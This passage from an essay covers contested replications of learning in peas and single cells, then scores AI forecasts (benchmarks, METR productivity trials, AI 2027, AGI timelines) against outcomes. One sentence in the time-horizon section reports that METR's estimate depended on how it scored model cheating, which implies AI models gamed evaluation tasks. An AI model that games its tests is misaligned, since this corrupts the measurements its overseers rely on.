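Claims about learning in plants depend on far fewer experiments, so a single replication can greatly affect what scientists believe. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn by association. They grew each seedling in a Y-shaped maze and trained it for three days with a fan and a light. The fan always came on before the light. The two came from the same arm of the maze for some seedlings and from opposite arms for others.

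Peas grow towards light anyway, so Gagliano and colleagues had to separate learning from this tendency. In the test, they turned on only the fan and positioned it so that a seedling that had learned what the breeze signalled would grow away from where the light had last been. In the two groups, 62% and 69% of the seedlings did so. Control seedlings, which had no fan during the test, all grew towards where the light had last been.

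Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more seedlings and blind scoring, and found no evidence of learning. His control seedlings also failed to grow reliably towards the last position of the light. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his version was unsuitable for testing associative learning. If the light does not attract the seedlings, they would not be expected to respond to a breeze that signals it.

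This objection is reasonable, and it weakens Markel's failed replication as evidence against learning in peas. But his control seedlings also raise a doubt about the original experiment. A seedling that grew into either arm at random would give the "learned" response half the time, so rates of 62% and 69% are impressive mainly because none of the original controls gave that response. If light attracts seedlings less reliably than those controls suggested, chance could explain much of the apparent learning.

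A better replication would first adjust the light until nearly all the control seedlings grew towards it, then train a large number of other seedlings in more than one laboratory and score the results blind. Until someone does this, the case for associative learning in peas rests mainly on one team's results, and it is too early to accept the claim or call it refuted.

### Learning in single cells

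In the early 1900s, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings claimed that a single cell seemed to take account of what it had already tried. Scientists dismissed the claim for decades but later found it largely right. Jennings studied *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell that attaches itself to a surface and draws in food by beating tiny hairs called cilia. He squirted it with carmine, a red powder. At first the cell did nothing. Then it bent away, briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, and contracted into its tube. After contracting several times, it let go and swam off. Its response changed even though the irritation stayed the same.

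In 1967 two researchers reported that they could not reproduce this sequence, and Jennings's finding lost credibility. But they had tested a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims freely much more of the time. A cell that readily swims away has less need for a series of responses that let it stay where it is. So although their result was good evidence about *S. coeruleus*, it was very little evidence about the species Jennings had studied.

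Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena tested *S. roeselii* again in 2019, using tiny plastic beads instead of carmine. They saw all the responses Jennings had described. Individual cells often skipped some responses or changed their order, but cells generally bent away or reversed their cilia before they contracted, and contracted before they let go.

The new experiment supports Jennings's description better than it supports the idea that the cells learn. After each contraction, a cell was about equally likely to contract again or let go, however many times it had contracted before. With those odds, one cell in eight will contract at least four times before letting go. Such a cell could behave this way without keeping any record of its earlier contractions, though an observer might think it had lost patience.

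Biologists have long accepted that single cells can *habituate*, or respond less and less to a repeated, harmless stimulus, but they have been much more doubtful about associative learning. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported it in *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. She repeatedly lowered a wire into a culture, sometimes with bacteria on it. Afterwards, more cells gathered on a clean wire in this culture than in cultures that had been exposed only to clean wires. Gelber concluded that the cells had learned to associate the wire with food. Donald Jensen objected that bacteria had probably come off the wire, so the cells might have been gathering where there was food.

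In 2021, Samuel Gershman and colleagues argued that the criticisms of Gelber were less decisive than people had thought, and that her work had been neglected partly because scientists assumed a single cell could not learn. They also pointed to newer evidence that learning may be more widespread in living things than those scientists assumed. These are good reasons to take her results seriously and to start with a higher prior that single cells can learn, but rereading old experiments can't rule out that the cells were following leftover food.

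A new experiment could test whether leftover bacteria explain why trained cells gather on a clean wire. After training, the researcher would move the cells to clean water before lowering a clean wire. A control group would receive the same amount of bacteria and the same number of dips of the wire, but never at the same time. If only the trained cells gathered on the wire, leftover bacteria could not be the reason.

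## Researchers' forecasts of AI checked against results

Anyone can check a forecast about AI by waiting, provided the forecaster said what would happen and by when, whereas finding out whether peas or single cells can learn takes new experiments. People can keep calling AI overrated whatever it achieves, but someone who gives an AI system a 5% chance of winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad can't change the question afterwards.

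An error in a forecast has a direction and a size. If a forecaster expects a score of 40% and the result is 60%, she was 20 points too low. For the probability of an event, a common measure is the *Brier score*:

(probability given − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

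Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster was wrong to call something unlikely. A long series of forecasts is better evidence. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and if about 80% of results fall inside the ranges she is 80% sure of.

### Scores that rose faster than expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from a 2022 tournament with what happened. The 169 participants were *superforecasters* (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments) and experts on AI and other subjects. By the time of the comparison, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI.

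| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both far worse than answering 50%.

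The four results are not independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 3 in 100,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 using the experts'. Because they are related, they are closer to one large surprise, which can happen to a calibrated forecaster, than to four separate ones.

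Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in another field. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Across all the questions whose answers were known, the two groups were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse, but individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

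The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

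A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average will solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and taking the best score from several models makes a lucky result more likely. The experts' forecast for 2026 was certainly too low, since the question counts the highest score, but it is less certain how far they underestimated the models' programming ability.

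Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. The highest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

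The record had therefore already passed the public's median forecast, and it would have to rise by another 18 minutes to reach the experts'. Some panellists may have answered after METR published the figure. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't settle the matter, because it was for 50% reliability and depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

### Forecasts for a single year

People did better when they looked only one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the forecasts of 421 people. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media account. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

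| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
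| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks accurate because it combines two opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The forecasters overreacted slightly to favourable evidence, whereas the people who judged pigs in Leach and colleagues' studies underreacted.

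Some people underestimated the Cybench score because they wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high computer security scores, which might attract scrutiny. They may not have underestimated what the models could do.

Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did, close to the ideal of 80%. For revenue and public concern, only 65% did, mainly because the figure for revenue was just 58%. However, the participants were all predicting the same seven outcomes, so one surprising outcome could make many ranges miss at once.

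People who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Programmers who expected AI to save them time

Forecasts of AI's usefulness are harder to check than forecasts of its scores, because you have to find out what would have happened without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years.

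The programmers listed real tasks from their projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported how long they had spent on each one. Because they fixed the list before the coin toss, they could not appear more productive with AI by splitting one task into three.

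| Who judged | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, before seeing the results | 39% less |
| 54 experts in machine learning, before seeing the results | 38% less |
| The programmers, before their tasks | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, needed about 119, and afterwards believed they had needed 80. The outside experts, who had read a detailed description of the trial and were paid for accuracy, made forecasts that were even further off.

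The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Screen recordings show that AI reduced the share of time they spent writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might make an hour feel shorter, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

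The trial is strong evidence that these programmers misjudged the tools they were using, but much weaker evidence about how useful AI was to programmers in general. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and all 16 programmers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to contribute. Someone starting a small new program might have saved a lot of time.

A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

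But METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants also withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI speeds up only half of a programmer's tasks and she withholds those, the experiment will find no benefit. The programmers' beliefs from early 2025 may therefore have become true of the tools they had a year later.

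In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers to estimate how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed may have increased more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an attractive display for their data.

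Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. This is close to the speedup the programmers in the trial believed they had, since a 20% saving in time means working 1.25 times as fast, but it differs from what the trial measured. However, the survey covered other kinds of workers and asked about value rather than speed. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or they may have relied on it too much.

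### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that takes 6.5 months in the scenario would take 10 months in reality.

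The figure depends on how the group combines its predictions. The group averaged categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The choice of comparison matters even more for METR's time horizon, which grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast from the group's model but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

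In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue, however, ended the year slightly ahead of the scenario, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project explains that METR's trial had not yet come out when the group made its estimate for early 2025, which it now thinks was too high. It puts the speed-up in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. A grade based on the level reached may therefore understate the progress made during the year.

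By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of progress to 70% to 90% of the predicted pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It had also dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The group now considers its prediction about public attention to AI its largest error, although it suspects that the survey question it used was a poor measure.

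It is also debatable whose mistake the 65% represents. The scenario has AI surpassing the best programmers in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, personally expected this around 2030. Progress slower than the scenario's therefore counts against the scenario but is consistent with Lifland's own forecast.

### Are scores underestimated and usefulness overestimated?

The tournament, the programming test and METR's trial suggest that researchers tend to underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and overestimate what the technology will do in practice. The reason may be that tests consist of short, tidy problems, while real work depends on unwritten knowledge.

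The other forecasts don't fit so well. People in the 2025 survey overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue by nearly half. AI 2027 is especially informative because the same people predicted a score on that benchmark, the speed-up of research and revenue. They overestimated the first two and slightly underestimated revenue.

Forecasts of AI's revenue and its effect on productivity could be wrong in opposite directions because customers who believe that a tool saves them time may pay for it even when it doesn't. Revenue would then grow faster than productivity. Most programmers in METR's trial kept using Cursor, the AI tool METR had given them. It is equally possible that the tools did save time for most customers, who were not experts working on code they had known for years.

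Differences between the forecasters could also explain the apparent pattern. The tournament's participants forecast about three years ahead. Those in the 2025 survey forecast one year ahead, had already seen AI exceed expectations, and were unusually inclined to expect rapid progress. Any of these differences may have made the survey's benchmark forecasts more accurate.

The choice of questions matters too. Forecasters usually receive questions about new and difficult tests, because nobody needs a forecast for a test that models already pass. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models take only months to master tests that were supposed to challenge them for years. If the designers of a test keep only the problems that current models get wrong, some of those failures will be due to bad luck, and the next models will score higher even if they are no better. These scores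 would be regressing to the mean, like the ratings of pigs that drifted downwards.

Flaws in a test can make a forecast look too high or too low. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified that could limit even a perfect programmer to 84%, so a forecast of 88% could be too high even if it was right about the models' ability. Epoch AI doubted that flaws had lowered the score, because the many models it had tested had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but some models may have remembered the original solutions. OSWorld's designers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so people who forecast its score in January were predicting the result of a different test.

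Underestimates can also be detected earlier than overestimates. A forecast of the highest score in 2026 proves too low as soon as any model beats it, but nobody can show that it is too high until the year is over. Both of the institute's recent examples, the programming test and the time horizon, are forecasts of this kind. Anyone who collects errors partway through the year will therefore miss the forecasts that turn out too high.

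### Forecasts that are still open

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, can't yet be scored. In the spring 2026 panel, experts thought it 80% likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that the median date on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2033 in February 2026. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives the Metaculus median as February 2033 on 4 September, so it had hardly moved.

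The gap of about 17 years between the panel and Metaculus partly reflects different definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general AI", whose criteria are easier to meet. When the median on a question like these moves later, forecasters now think the earlier date was too soon. The earlier date may still prove right, and different people may have joined since. A shift in either direction is a change of opinion, and nobody can tell whether a forecast was an overestimate or an underestimate until the question has an answer.

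A panel vote on whether AGI exists gives the question an answer, but it also means that panellists are predicting one another's opinions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers objected to how it had presented such a question. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A panellist could be certain that progress will be moderate and also certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", so her 30% is not the probability she gives to rapid progress.

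Forecasts for 2026 should provide a better test of the pattern. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collects predictions of benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. Once the year is over, researchers can check whether the people who underestimated the scores also overestimated the speed-up. They will still need a way to measure the speed-up that doesn't depend on programmers agreeing to work without AI.
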